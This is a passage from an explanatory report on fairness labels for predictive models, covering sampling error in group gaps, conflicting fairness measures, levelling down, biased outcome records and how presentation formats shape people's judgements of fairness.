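Many labels and fairness tools report the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups. Chance alone inflates that number. Suppose the lender's model really does have a true positive rate of 80% in every part of group B. Some parts will have a lucky sample and others an unlucky one, and the largest gap always compares the luckiest with the unluckiest. These are the gaps one would expect, on the normal approximation, from splitting the same 80 repayers more and more finely:

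| Number of groups | Repayers in each | Expected largest gap |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 40 | 7 points |
| 3 | about 27 | 13 points |
| 4 | 20 | 18 points |
| 6 | about 13 | 28 points |

The gap grows because each rate becomes less certain as its group shrinks, and because having more rates makes extreme values more likely. With six groups of 13, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in one rate) is about 11 points, and the expected gap between the highest and lowest rates is about 2.5 times that.

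Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found this inflation in all six summary measures they examined. Every measure overstated the true differences in their simulations of 5,000 people split into 5 to 150 groups. On a label, this means that a vendor that reports six groups will tend to look less fair than one that reports two, and a vendor with a small test set will look less fair than one with a large test set, even if their models are identical. Fixing the groups in advance solves the first problem but does not correct for differences in test set size.

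Lum and colleagues recommend measuring the spread between groups by the variance, because it is simple to correct for sampling error. The observed variance is, on average, the true variance plus the average sampling variance of the groups' rates, so subtracting the average sampling variance gives an estimate of the true variance. They tried a version of this on a model that predicts whether people in a US census dataset earn over $50,000. The true positive rate appeared to vary across races and across age groups before the correction, but the corrected results were consistent with no variation. A corrected variance is better than the largest gap for comparing models, though few purchasers would know how to interpret it.

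The published results of the crisis-line software show the same effect. In the groups with more than 200 conversations, the software found between 85% and 87% of the issues that applied. The lowest figure in the table was 73%, for First Nations users (10 conversations), and the highest was 91%, for disabled users (19 conversations). The figure for Indigenous users, a category that would normally include First Nations people, was 88%, based on 74 conversations. Obadinma and colleagues printed the group sizes, so a careful reader can spot the problem, but they gave no intervals. They described the software as unbiased across groups, partly because of a p-value below 0.001, although a value that low would normally indicate a difference.

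Naming the worst-served group is risky too. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) repeatedly audited models trained on US census survey data, varying only the random seed, which also changed the people sampled. Between two runs of the same ordinary method, the worst-served combination of race and sex changed 58% of the time, even though a typical group had about 160 people. Tomar recommends reporting both the worst-served group and how often it changes.

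### Minimum sizes, intervals and pooled estimates

The easiest remedy is a minimum group size. Tomar leaves out groups with fewer than 25 people, and *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026), a study of estimates from school assessments, gives a reporting threshold of 62. Neither number guarantees much precision. With a true positive rate of 80%, the interval is about 16 points either way for 25 people and 10 points for 62. The minimum should apply to the number of people used to calculate each measure. Of 25 applicants from group B, only about 10 would repay, and a true positive rate measured on 10 people has an interval of 25 points either way. A row may therefore include a selection rate but not a true positive rate.

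Printing an interval beside each figure keeps the row in the label and shows how uncertain the figure is. Readers need to know that a wide interval means the test was inconclusive. Herlihy and colleagues found wide, overlapping intervals for their diabetes model's false negative rates in most groups. They conclude that the sample was too small, not that the model performed equally well for everyone. As with FA\*IR's repeated checks, the chance of at least one error grows with the number of intervals. With six independent groups, there is about a one in four chance that at least one 95% interval misses the true value. Sutariya and Petersen correct their significance tests for this.

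*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) turns the interval into a score. If a group's rate is 20 points below everyone else's and the interval for that gap runs from 5 to 35 points, the score is 5, the part of the gap that chance is unlikely to explain. If the interval includes zero, there may be no gap, and the score is zero. This stops a model from looking unfair because of noise. But a group of 13 people will usually score zero however the model treats them, and so will a large group that the model treats equally. A label would need to show the interval beside the score so that readers could tell these two cases apart.

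Himmelreich and colleagues describe two ways to assign the burden of proof. An optimist considers a model fair until the data show otherwise, while a pessimist considers it unfair until the data show that it performs well enough for every group. Suppose a hospital or bank requires a true positive rate of 75%, and one group has 13 people for whom the outcome is true. By Himmelreich and colleagues' formulas, the optimist would accept a model that identified as few as 7 of the 13, while the pessimist would require at least 12. The pessimist's rule suits a purchaser better because it gives the vendor a reason to collect more data, which the vendor can usually do. However, applying the rule strictly to every small group would rule out almost any model.

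Statisticians can also get more out of small samples by pooling. A shrinkage estimate moves each group's rate towards the overall rate, and moves it further when the group is small:

estimate = overall rate + w × (group's rate − overall rate)

The weight w is the true variance between groups divided by the sum of that variance and the group's sampling variance. Suppose the overall rate is 80%, groups' true rates typically differ from it by 5 percentage points, and the model identifies 8 of a group's 13 repayers, or 62%. Then w is about 0.17 and the estimate is 77%. If the model had identified 80 of 130, the same 62%, w would be 0.67 and the estimate 68%.

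Pooling works well on average. In Herlihy and colleagues' diabetas data, three pooling methods were much more accurate than separate estimates for groups of 25 or fewer. Their own method also borrows from related groups, such as other women or other people over 80, and its intervals were up to 20% narrower but still reliable. Medical statisticians have the same problem when a drug trial reports results for many types of patient, and *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) notes that regulatory guidance already covers shrinkage.

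Pooling is least accurate, however, for a group that really is different. If the true rate in the group of 13 is 62%, an estimate of 77% hides most of the problem. Some methods also understate the uncertainty. In the 2026 study of school assessments, the standard pooled estimates had intervals that were too narrow, and a more cautious method with wider intervals captured the true averages more often. A label that prints a pooled estimate should therefore also print the raw count ("8 of 13"). Whoever sets the format should prescribe the method, because a vendor could otherwise choose the one that makes its model look best.

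### Whether to hide small groups

Many evaluations leave out small groups or merge them into "other", and New York City's rules let auditors omit small categories from impact ratios. Lum and colleagues object that this may further marginalise already marginalised people. Herlihy and colleagues add that merged groups can have little in common, so merging may hide harm to one of them. Groups are often small because the dataset underrepresents them, and a model trained on few examples of a group is more likely to perform badly for it. Leaving out or merging small groups therefore hides the results most likely to be poor.

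It also rewards vendors for having little data. Himmelreich and colleagues find the same fault in a well-known measure that multiplies each group's gap by the group's share of the population. A gap of 70 points counts as 14 if the group makes up 20% of the data, but as 0.7 if it makes up 1%. If the limit were one point, no model could fail the test because of a group smaller than 1%, and a vendor could improve its result by collecting fewer records from the people its model serves worst.

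One serious reply to the objection is that a percentage based on a handful of people can exaggerate the gap between groups. As Lum and colleagues point out, this may lead developers to adjust a model unnecessarily and make it worse for everyone. That is a good argument against printing "73%" alone, but a much weaker one if the label also gives the count and the interval. Privacy is a stronger reply. If a label for a company's promotion software says that it wrongly rejected all three people in a group, their colleagues may be able to work out who they are. The label should then withhold the rate, but it can keep the row and state that there were too few people to report.

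The best answer is to test more people from small groups, which a vendor can do by sampling them deliberately. For a test set of chest X-rays, Sutariya and Petersen sampled 35 positive cases of each diagnosis from each of five racial groups, or as many as existed. This leaves true positive rates intact but changes the base rate, so the vendor would have to calculate predictive value from other data or adjust for the difference. To measure a true positive rate of 80% to within 5 points, the lender would need about 246 repayers in each of the six parts of group B, or about 3,700 applicants from a group that supplied 200. A small lender could not test that many alone, but a vendor that sells the same model to fifty lenders might be able to, and a purchaser who sees a row marked "13 repayers, too few to report" has grounds to ask for a larger test.

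## Which measures to report, and why they disagree

Testing more people would make the lender's figures more certain, but it would not settle which of them belong on the label. These are the main measures for the 1,000 applicants in the lending example:

| Measure | Calculation | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Accuracy | Correct predictions ÷ all applicants | 640/800 = 80% | 160/200 = 80% |
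| True positive rate | Approved repayers ÷ all repayers | 384/480 = 80% | 64/80 = 80% |
| False positive rate | Approved non-repayers ÷ all non-repayers | 64/320 = 20% | 24/120 = 20% |
| Selection rate | Approved applicants ÷ all applicants | 448/800 = 56% | 88/200 = 44% |
| Predictive value | Approved repayers ÷ approved applicants | 384/448 = 86% | 64/88 = 73% |

The same 1,000 decisions could support three conflicting conclusions. A vendor that printed only the top three rows could present the model as perfectly even-handed. One critic could cite the selection rates, whose impact ratio is 0.79, and object that the lender turns group B away too often. Another could cite the predictive values and object that the lender is too lenient with group B, because 27% of approved applicants in that group default, compared with 14% in group A.

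### Where the disagreement comes from

The base rate of repayment is 60% in group A and 40% in group B. The model approves 80% of repayers and 20% of non-repayers in each group. Because group A has a higher share of repayers, its approvals include six good loans for every bad one, compared with fewer than three in group B.

The general relationship follows from counting the people a model flags. If p is the base rate, a share p × TPR of the group are true positives and a share (1 − p) × FPR are false positives, where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Dividing the false positives by the true positives gives (1 − PPV)/PPV, where PPV is the predictive value. Rearranged, this is

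FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

The right-hand side is 1.5 × 0.167 × 0.8 = 0.2 for group A and 0.667 × 0.375 × 0.8 = 0.2 for group B. If two groups have the same predictive value and true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this identity to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. The tool's maker replied that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be correct for both races. Both claims were correct, and in the data, from Broward County, Florida, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With those base rates, the identity implies that if predictive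 values and true positive rates were equal for both races, the false positive rate would be 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants.

The lender could try to fix one of its gaps by changing the cut-off for group B, leaving aside whether the law would allow that. In this illustration, a stricter cut-off equalises predictive values and a looser one equalises selection rates:

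| | Group A | Group B now | Group B, stricter | Group B, looser |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Repayers approved | 384 of 480 | 64 of 80 | 48 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Non-repayers approved | 64 of 320 | 24 of 120 | 8 of 120 | 40 of 120 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 80% | 76% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 60% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 7% | 33% |
| Selection rate | 56% | 44% | 28% | 56% |
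| Predictive value | 86% | 73% | 86% | 64% |

Each change creates new gaps between the groups. The stricter cut-off brings the impact ratio to 0.5, where parity is 1, and rejects 16 more people who would have repaid. The looser one approves 24 more people, 16 of whom would default.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for models that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. The first of their three conditions is that scores are calibrated in each group, so that the outcome is true for about 70% of the people who score 70%. The other two are that both groups have the same average score among people for whom the outcome is true, and the same average score among people for whom it is false.

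A few lines of algebra show why these conditions conflict. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, p. Call the average score x among people for whom the outcome is true and y among the others. Then p = px + (1 − p)y, which rearranges to

y/(1 − x) = p/(1 − p)

If x and y are the same in both groups, p must be the same too, unless prediction is perfect (x = 1 and y = 0). Kleinberg and colleagues stress that this holds for any method of producing the scores, so replacing the model with a human expert would not avoid it.

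*Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) mentions one more exception for yes-or-no decisions, which is a model that makes no false positives. A lender that approved only applicants who were certain to repay would have a predictive value of 100% and a false positive rate of zero in both groups. It could also approve the same share of repayers in each group, though it would probably make very few loans.

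### How close to equal a model can get

Few purchasers need measures to be exactly equal. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) found that if differences of up to five percentage points are acceptable, a model could often satisfy all three conditions (on false positives, false negatives and predictive value) when base rates differed between groups by up to 10 points, and sometimes by up to 20. They also tested 32 combinations of an outcome and an attribute, from five datasets that included Taiwanese loans and Ukrainian school exams. In 29 of them, they could select a list of people that met all three conditions without lowering predictive value.

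This is consistent with the theorems. Kleinberg and colleagues had already shown that approximate fairness requires approximately equal base rates or approximately perfect prediction, and *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) proved that a related conflict eases gradually as the conditions loosen. Bell and colleagues estimated how much room there is for approximate fairness in practice.

The 29 successes are less encouraging than they sound. Bell and colleagues chose the lists using the true outcomes, so they showed that a fair list exists but not how to train a model to find one. Some successes also came only with very short lists. In a Bangladeshi diabetes dataset, where 90% of the women and 45% of the men had the condition, only lists containing 5% to 10% of the patients worked. A list that short misses nearly everyone with diabetes, so the true positive rates for both sexes are close to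 zero and easily fall within five points of each other.

The same difference in base rates also matters more when the outcome is rare, because the identity depends on the odds, p/(1 − p). Base rates of 50% and 40% give odds of 1 and 0.67, a ratio of 1.5. Base rates of 20% and 10% are also 10 points apart, but their odds ratio is 2.25. One of the three failures in Bell and colleagues' test was a Ukrainian exam outcome with base rates of about 4% for girls and 11% for boys.

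The lender's base rates are 20 points apart, and its model isn't good enough to meet a five-point margin. If group A's results stayed the same, the most favourable values the margin allows for group B would be a true positive rate of 85% and a false positive rate of 15%. Group B's predictive value would still be only 79%, nearly seven points below group A's. A better model could meet the margin. With a true positive rate of 90% in both groups, and false positive rates of 10% in A and 7% in B, the predictive values would be 93% and 90%. Because improving the model can reduce the conflict, a purchaser has good reason to ask about better data before accepting that a trade-off is unavoidable.

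However, better prediction would not make the selection rates more equal. A perfect model would approve exactly the people who would repay, 60% of group A and 40% of group B. Its impact ratio would be 0.67, lower than the 0.79 of the lender's imperfect model.

### Matching the measure to the decision

Since the measures answer different questions, the right ones depend on what the decision maker needs to know.

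An employer or regulator needs selection rates to check whether groups have similar access to jobs. Chouldechova considers these rates well suited to employment and admissions, where law or policy may call for selecting similar proportions of each group. But they don't measure whether the decisions are correct, so an employer could equalise them by choosing carefully among men and at random among women.

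Selection rates are less useful in medicine. *What is Fair?* (Gao, Chou and colleagues, 2024), a review of fairness measures in health, gives the example of multiple sclerosis, which is more common in women. A model that flagged equal shares of men and women would either miss women who have the disease or worry men who don't. A hospital committee choosing a screening tool mainly needs the true positive rate, because missing a disease is usually the worst error. One study in the review found that chest X-ray models missed disease more often in several underserved groups, including Hispanic women. In emergency screening for COVID-19, both error rates mattered because missed cases left patients without proper monitoring and false alarms led to unnecessary tests.

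When a positive prediction brings a penalty, the false positive rate measures how often people who don't warrant the penalty receive it. Chouldechova calculates the effect on sentencing under a simple policy that gives people rated high-risk a longer sentence. If the rating adds two years and the false positive rates of two groups differ by 20 percentage points, people who would not have reoffended serve an average of 0.4 years more in the group with the higher rate than in the other.

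A clinician who receives a model's alert wants to know how likely the alert is to be right, which is the model's predictive value. An employer wants to know the same about a hiring model's recommendations. In *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination*, equal predictive value in hiring means that the men an employer hires are as likely to be skilled as the women it hires. When predictive value is unequal, the employer has a reason to trust recommendations for one sex less, which can lead to discrimination.

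Some decisions need several measures. Bell and colleagues describe a school that uses a model to offer tutoring to pupils at risk of failing. The school needs the true positive rate to check that it isn't missing pupils who need help. If it has few places, it also needs predictive value to know how many will go to pupils who would have passed anyway.

Accuracy is the least informative of the five measures. With the stricter cut-off in the table above, the lender is 80% accurate for both groups even though it approves 80% of group A's repayers and only 60% of group B's. Accuracy can also differ between groups when their error rates are equal. A model that approved 90% of repayers and rejected 70% of non-repayers in both groups would be 82% accurate for group A and 78% accurate for group B, because their base rates differ.

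A label for a yes-or-no model should report at least the base rate, selection rate, true positive rate, false positive rate and predictive value for each group. All five come from the same four counts, so the vendor needs no extra data.

### Differences, ratios and the four-fifths rule

Two common ways to compare a pair of rates are by difference, such as the lender's 12-point gap in selection rates, and by ratio, such as its impact ratio of 0.79. *Fair Enough?* recommends differences when readers want the comparison on the same scale as the rates, and ratios when they care about relative disparity.

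The difference between two groups' rates and the ratio of those rates can give opposite impressions. If an employer hires 3% of male applicants and 1.5% of female applicants, the difference is only 1.5 points, but men are twice as likely to be hired. A weakness of ratios is that they depend on which outcome one counts. If a lender approves 98% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio of approval rates is 0.92, which seems close to equal. But the lender rejects 2% of the first group and 10% of the second, so members of the second are five times as likely to be rejected. The difference is eight points whether one counts approvals or rejections.

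American employment law has a well-known threshold for ratios, the four-fifths rule. Under the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), federal agencies will generally treat a selection rate for a race, sex or ethnic group that is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2013). The guidelines were still in the federal code in June 2026, but the rule may not last much longer. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old hiring guidelines, apparently these ones.

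The rule applies to hiring, where its threshold is useful for deciding when to ask an employer to justify its selection method. Labels for other kinds of model could borrow the threshold, but that would be a mistake if readers took it as a test of whether a model predicts well. The lender's model narrowly fails with a ratio of 0.79, and a perfect model would fail by more. The looser cut-off passes with a ratio of 1, even though it approves a third of the group B applicants who wouldn't repay.

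Printing both groups' rates lets the reader calculate either the difference or the ratio. If there is room for only one comparison, a difference suits common outcomes and a ratio rare ones.

### Closing a gap by making someone worse off

A more serious problem with both differences and ratios is that they improve when the model performs worse for the better-served group. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down. They illustrate it with an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cancers among Black patients than among white ones.

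The developers begin by taking the Black patients whom the system was least confident in rating low-risk, and rating them high-risk instead. This catches more cancers at the cost of more unnecessary scans. Eventually, any further change would cause an unacceptable number of false alarms, and a gap remains. The developers can still close it by changing some white patients' ratings from high-risk to low-risk. With invented numbers for 100 patients of each race who will develop cancer, the steps look like this:

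| | White patients identified | Black patients identified | Gap | Worst-served group |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original system | 85 | 65 | 20 points | 65% |
| More Black patients rated high-risk | 85 | 75 | 10 points | 75% |
| Fewer white patients rated high-risk | 75 | 75 | 0 points | 75% |

The last version misses ten more cancers among white patients than the middle version and catches no more among Black patients. A purchaser who saw only the gap between the groups would choose the last version. One who saw only the rate for the worst-served group could not tell the two versions apart. A purchaser who saw the rates for both groups could see that the middle version is clearly better.

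Developers can produce this outcome without intending to. They often look for the most accurate model that also meets a limit on the gap. Both groups have some predictions that the model was unsure about, and changing these reduces accuracy only slightly. The way to lose the least accuracy is therefore usually to raise the lower rate a little and lower the higher one. Mittelstadt and colleagues demonstrated the effect by running tutorial code from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360. They also cite a review of computer-vision methods, most of which had narrowed the gap by lowering the average true positive rate of every group.

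The same thing can happen when a buyer uses a fairness label to choose between finished models. Mittelstadt and colleagues consider gaps a useful warning that a model may be harming some people, but object to using them to decide which model to deploy. They propose a minimum rate for every group instead. For example, a hospital might require a true positive rate of at least 75% for every group of patients. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests another safeguard, which combines equality between groups with a baseline for each group taken from the model with no fairness requirement.

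There is some evidence of levelling down outside the laboratory. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) examined the system that Meta built to comply with a legal settlement over discrimination in advertising. The system improved the settlement's measures of fairness but raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities such as housing. The settlement did not require Meta to maintain the total number of times people saw the ads.

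Levelling down is avoidable in at least some cases. *FairGen* (2026), a paper on generating synthetic medical images, reports narrower gaps between patient groups without worse results for the group that had done better. A label could show whether a gap narrowed through levelling down by printing each group's rate beside its rate in the vendor's previous version.

The argument for minimum rates is strongest in cases like cancer screening, where identifying one patient's tumour takes nothing from another patient. It is weaker when people compete for a fixed number of places. If an employer has ten jobs to fill, hiring more women means hiring fewer men, and a lower selection rate for men does not show that the employer has wasted anything. In such cases, it is reasonable to look at gaps in selection rates.

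### Whether a gap shows that a model is unfair

A performance gap between groups may come from a badly built model, but a good model can have one too. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, studied models that make the best possible predictions from the available data. They considered six ways groups can differ, such as in their characteristics, how common the outcome is, or how those characteristics relate to the outcome. In all six cases, the models could still perform unequally across groups on at least one measure.

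A second lender shows how this happens. Its applicants are either strong or weak, and in both groups 90% of strong applicants and 30% of weak ones repay. But half of group A's applicants are strong, compared with one in six of group B's, so the base rates are again 60% and 40%. The lender approves every strong applicant and rejects every weak one.

| Per 600 applicants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
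| Strong applicants, and how many repay | 300 (270) | 100 (90) |
| Weak applicants, and how many would repay | 300 (90) | 500 (150) |
| True positive rate | 270/360 = 75% | 90/240 = 38% |
| False positive rate | 30/240 = 13% | 10/360 = 3% |
| Predictive value | 90% | 90% |

This lender treats applicants with the same prospects identically, but its true positive rates are 37.5 points apart because more of group B's repayers look like weak applicants on paper.

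Pfohl and colleagues suggest checking for this by reweighting the data. If one weights group A's applicants so that only one in six is strong, the group's true positive rate also becomes 38% and the gap disappears. A gap that remains after reweighting needs another explanation. Pfohl and colleagues tried the method on US census survey data. Differences in people's characteristics explained much of the variation between racial groups in predictions of income, but did not generally explain the variation in predictions of who had public health insurance.

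A model can pass this check even if it ignores important information about everyone, because people with the same characteristics get equally bad predictions. In the example, the lender might find many of group B's 150 overlooked repayers by using, say, rent payments or more complete credit records. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* (Petersen, 2023) makes a similar point about medicine. A model may do worse for a group because the training data included too few of its members, or because their measurements are poorer, as with abdominal ultrasound in obese patients. More data of the same sort may fix the first problem, but the second requires better measurements. A gap is therefore a good reason to ask the vendor what caused it and whether anyone has tried to reduce it.

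People's judgements of fairness also seem to depend on what they think caused a gap. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked 85 people about a hospital system that predicts cancer in two groups, Race A and Race B. Participants learned how accurate a separate model was when trained on each race alone, and how much training data there was for each. In one question, the separate models were 88% accurate for Race A and 78% for Race B, and Race A had three times as much data. Participants then rated the fairness of three candidate models, from 1 to 7:

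- 88% accurate for both races
- 83% accurate for both races
- 88% accurate for Race A and 78% for Race B

The survey had 28 questions, one for each combination of seven versions of the accuracy information and four versions of the data information. When the separate models were equally accurate, participants rated both equal candidates as fairer than the unequal one. When participants had no accuracy information, they preferred the candidate that gave both races the higher accuracy to each of the others by a statistically significant margin.

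The pattern changed when the separate models differed by 10 points. In all four versions of that information, the candidate that preserved the difference had the highest average rating. It rated significantly higher than the candidate at the midpoint. Its lead over the candidate with the higher accuracy for both groups was less certain, since the p-value was below 0.1 in three of the four versions, a looser standard than the usual 0.05.

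The amount of training data for each race also affected participants' ratings. When Race A had 3 or 20 times as much data and also the higher accuracy, ratings of the three candidates did not differ significantly. When Race A had more data but lower accuracy, participants rated the unequal candidate significantly higher in three of four comparisons. Tong and colleagues interpret this to mean that people accept a gap more readily when it seems to come from the difficulty of the task than when it could come from unequal amounts of data.

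People might dislike the midpoint because it lowers accuracy for Race A by five points. Their lukewarm response to 88% for everyone is harder to explain, because that candidate makes nobody worse off. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants used the separate models as a reference point. Some may also have doubted that a model could gain 10 points for Race B, though the study did not test this.

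These results are a weak guide to what hospital committees or patients would think. Tong and colleagues recruited through computer science mailing lists at their university, graduate residences and LinkedIn groups on data science, between November 2023 and January 2024. The average age was 30, and 52 of the 85 participants rated their knowledge of machine learning above the middle of the scale. Another 295 people started the survey but did not finish it or failed the attention and consistency checks. Participants also saw only accuracy, so they could not tell whether the errors were missed cancers or false alarms. Still, the study suggests that explaining a gap on a label could change how fair the model looks, which is a reason to be careful about who writes the explanation.

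### When the recorded outcome is itself unfair

All of these measures except the selection rate compare the model's predictions with what somebody recorded. If discrimination affected those records, the fairness label will be wrong in ways that more data cannot reveal.

Suppose the original lender counts 120 people in group B as non-repayers, but 20 of them defaulted because it charged them more, and would have repaid on the terms it offers group A. If the model rejected all 20, it approved only 64 of the 100 creditworthy applicants in group B, a true positive rate of 64%. If it approved all 20, the rate is 84%. The label would show 80% in either case. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) analyses this kind of error in general. When records miss people for whom the outcome is true, the real predictive value can't be lower than the recorded one, but the real error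 rates may be higher or lower.

The same objection applies to COMPAS, because the records show who was rearrested, and some people who commit crimes are never caught. If police watch black neighbourhoods more closely, part of the difference between base rates of 51% and 39% reflects policing. The identity still holds for the recorded figures, but it no longer shows that real differences in behaviour make the gap in false positives unavoidable.

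Gao and colleagues describe a health-care case in which the problem was the choice of outcome to predict. Developers trained a commercial tool to predict health costs, although it was meant to find patients who needed extra care. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. A label that compared the tool's predictions with later spending could have shown good results for both groups.

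This also weakens the case for accepting gaps because they only reflect differences in base rates. Pfohl and colleagues assume that the data are free of such bias and that accurate prediction serves everyone's interests, but they warn readers not to take either for granted. Even accurate records may reflect past injustice. If employers have underpaid group B for years, fewer of its members can afford to repay a loan, and a lender that predicts this correctly will keep refusing them credit. Whether it should do so is a moral and legal question that can't be settled by measuring its error rates.

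A label can at least state exactly what the model predicts and where the records came from. The description "predicts health-care spending over the next year, from insurance claims" gives a hospital committee a chance to notice that the model predicts spending rather than need, which "predicts patient need" would hide.

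## Text, charts, scores and warnings

The wording of a line and the form of its figures can both affect what a committee notices. A label could show the lender's selection rates as a sentence, a table, a pair of bars, part of a score out of 100 or a red warning. Experiments show that these choices can change which model people pick and how much they trust it, even when the models themselves don't change.

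### The same returns in text and in bars

*My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?* (Gaba, Kaufman and colleagues, 2023) reports three online experiments in which people in the United States chose between pairs of investment models. In each pair, one model earned the same return for men and women, while the other earned more on average but favoured one gender. For example, the fair model might return 50% to everyone, and the biased one 40% to men and 80% to women, an average of 60%. Participants saw the returns for each gender, but the researchers did not tell them the averages or which model was biased.

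In the first experiment, 1,326 people made 48 choices each. Some saw the returns as text and others as bars. Participants chose the fair model 49.8% of the time with text and 34.8% with bars. Gaba and colleagues think that numbers in a sentence are easy to subtract from each other, whereas a tall bar draws attention to the largest return. The reasons people gave fit this explanation, as those who saw bars were more likely to say they had picked the model that earned the most for their own gender.

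Some participants invested for themselves and others for a client whose gender they did not know. These are the shares who chose the fair model:

| | Biased model favoured participant's gender | Biased model favoured the other gender |
|---|---:|---:|
| Men, for themselves | 17.3% | 49.6% |
| Women, for themselves | 26.1% | 68.5% |
| Men, for a client | 35.0% | 41.7% |
| Women, for a client | 41.6% | 58.4% |

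Women chose the fair model more often than men in every row (48.7% of the time overall, compared with 35.9% for men). The client rows are more relevant to fairness labels, because a hospital committee or an employer decides on behalf of other people. Participants still leaned towards the model that favoured their own gender when they invested for a client, but much less. Overall, having a client raised the share of fair choices only slightly, from 33.4% to 38.4% among men and from 47.3% to 50.0% among women, and the effect almost disappeared in the third experiment.

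The second experiment tested whether the advantage of text held for other wordings and chart styles. It had 410 participants, eight wordings and four kinds of bar chart, including one with pink and blue bars. The fair model always returned 50%. The biased one returned either 55% to one gender and 65% to the other, or 35% and 85%. Wording and chart style made little difference. This time, participants chose the fair model slightly less often with text (41.0%) than with bars (42.7%).

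Gaba and colleagues argue that this does not contradict their first result, because the first experiment covered many degrees of bias and the second only two, so the averages are not comparable. They may be right, since text could help at some degrees of bias and not at others. If so, the 15-point advantage of text does not hold at every degree of bias, and the second experiment included both a small gap and a large one. They took the two degrees of bias from the first experiment, so they could have tested their explanation by comparing text with bars at those same points in the earlier data, but their discussion includes no such comparison.

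The reversal is probably noise. Its p-value is below 0.001, but Gaba and colleagues calculated it by resampling the responses 100 times for each combination of format, bias and gender, then treating the 9,600 results as separate observations. With enough resampling, almost any difference would look significant. With only about 200 people per format, chance could easily produce a gap of less than two points. Text therefore had a clear advantage in only one of the two experiments. That is too little evidence to rule out bar charts on labels, though it is a reason to print the exact figure beside each bar.

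A higher share of "fair" choices is not always an improvement, either. When the biased model returned 55% and 65%, both men and women earned more from it than from the fair model's 50%. Choosing the fair model would have meant levelling down, and only 25.7% of participants chose it. When the biased model returned 35% and 85%, one gender earned less from it than from the fair model, and 58.0% chose the fair model. Some people were willing to level down, however. In some pairs in the first experiment, a participant's own gender earned the same from either model and the other gender earned more from the biased one. Men chose the biased model in 69.3% of these cases and women in 41.4%.

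Participants received the same payment whatever they chose. A purchaser with a budget and a legal department might weigh fairness and performance differently. The experiments also used only one notion of fairness, equal average returns for men and women, which is closest to comparing selection rates. Participants didn't have to interpret a false positive rate or choose between two measures that gave conflicting results.

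### Text against scatterplots

Van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues (2021) compared text with scatterplots in *Effect of Information Presentation on Fairness Perceptions of Machine Learning Predictors*. They recruited 80 Americans online and analysed the answers of 75. Participants judged whether an algorithm should use particular pieces of information, such as a person's age, the size of a loan or the number of previous convictions, to predict loan repayment or reoffending. Some saw a short written summary of the data, and others saw a scatterplot of individual records.

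Overall, people were more willing to include a piece of information when they had read about it in text, but the effect depended on the kind of information. Based on the researchers' statistical model, text in the lending scenario roughly doubled the odds that a participant would include the size of the loan, but cut the odds for age by more than half. A label's format could therefore make people more accepting of some lines and less accepting of others.

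Van Berkel and colleagues suggest that scatterplots showed differences between groups more clearly. Gaba and colleagues explained their own result in nearly the opposite way, saying that text makes differences easier to work out. They could both be right, since a scatterplot is very different from a chart with two bars, but neither study tested its explanation directly. Confusion may also have played a part. People who saw scatterplots split by outcome were less confident in their decisions than the other participants, and one called the graphs "incredibly difficult for me to decipher". A scatterplot is a poor choice for a label anyway, because a label shows only a few rates for each group.

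On a scale from 0 to 100, women in this study rated the fairness of using this information at 53 on average, and men rated it at 65. A vendor that tests a draft label on a mostly male team may get a misleadingly favourable reaction.

### Extra detail

More detail can make a discriminatory model look better. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, tested this with a deliberately crude model of who passes the American bar exam, which most people must pass to practise law. It predicted that every Black man would fail and that everyone else would pass. Its accuracy was 93.7%, lower than the 94.8% achieved by predicting that everyone would pass.

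Each of the 83 participants looked at eight candidates and predicted whether each would pass. The researchers divided them into three groups:

- The baseline group saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note on who had developed the model.
- The second group also saw accuracy statistics.
- The third group saw all of this, plus charts of the candidate's characteristics and short profiles of similar candidates.

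All the added information was correct, but none of it helped people judge whether the model was fair. Participants in the third group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two. They also trusted it more, scoring an average of 25.3 on the study's trust scale, compared with 16.8 in the baseline group. In open comments, 12 of the 28 people in the baseline group mentioned problems with race or gender, and fewer did so in the groups that saw more information. No participant fully worked out how the model made its predictions.

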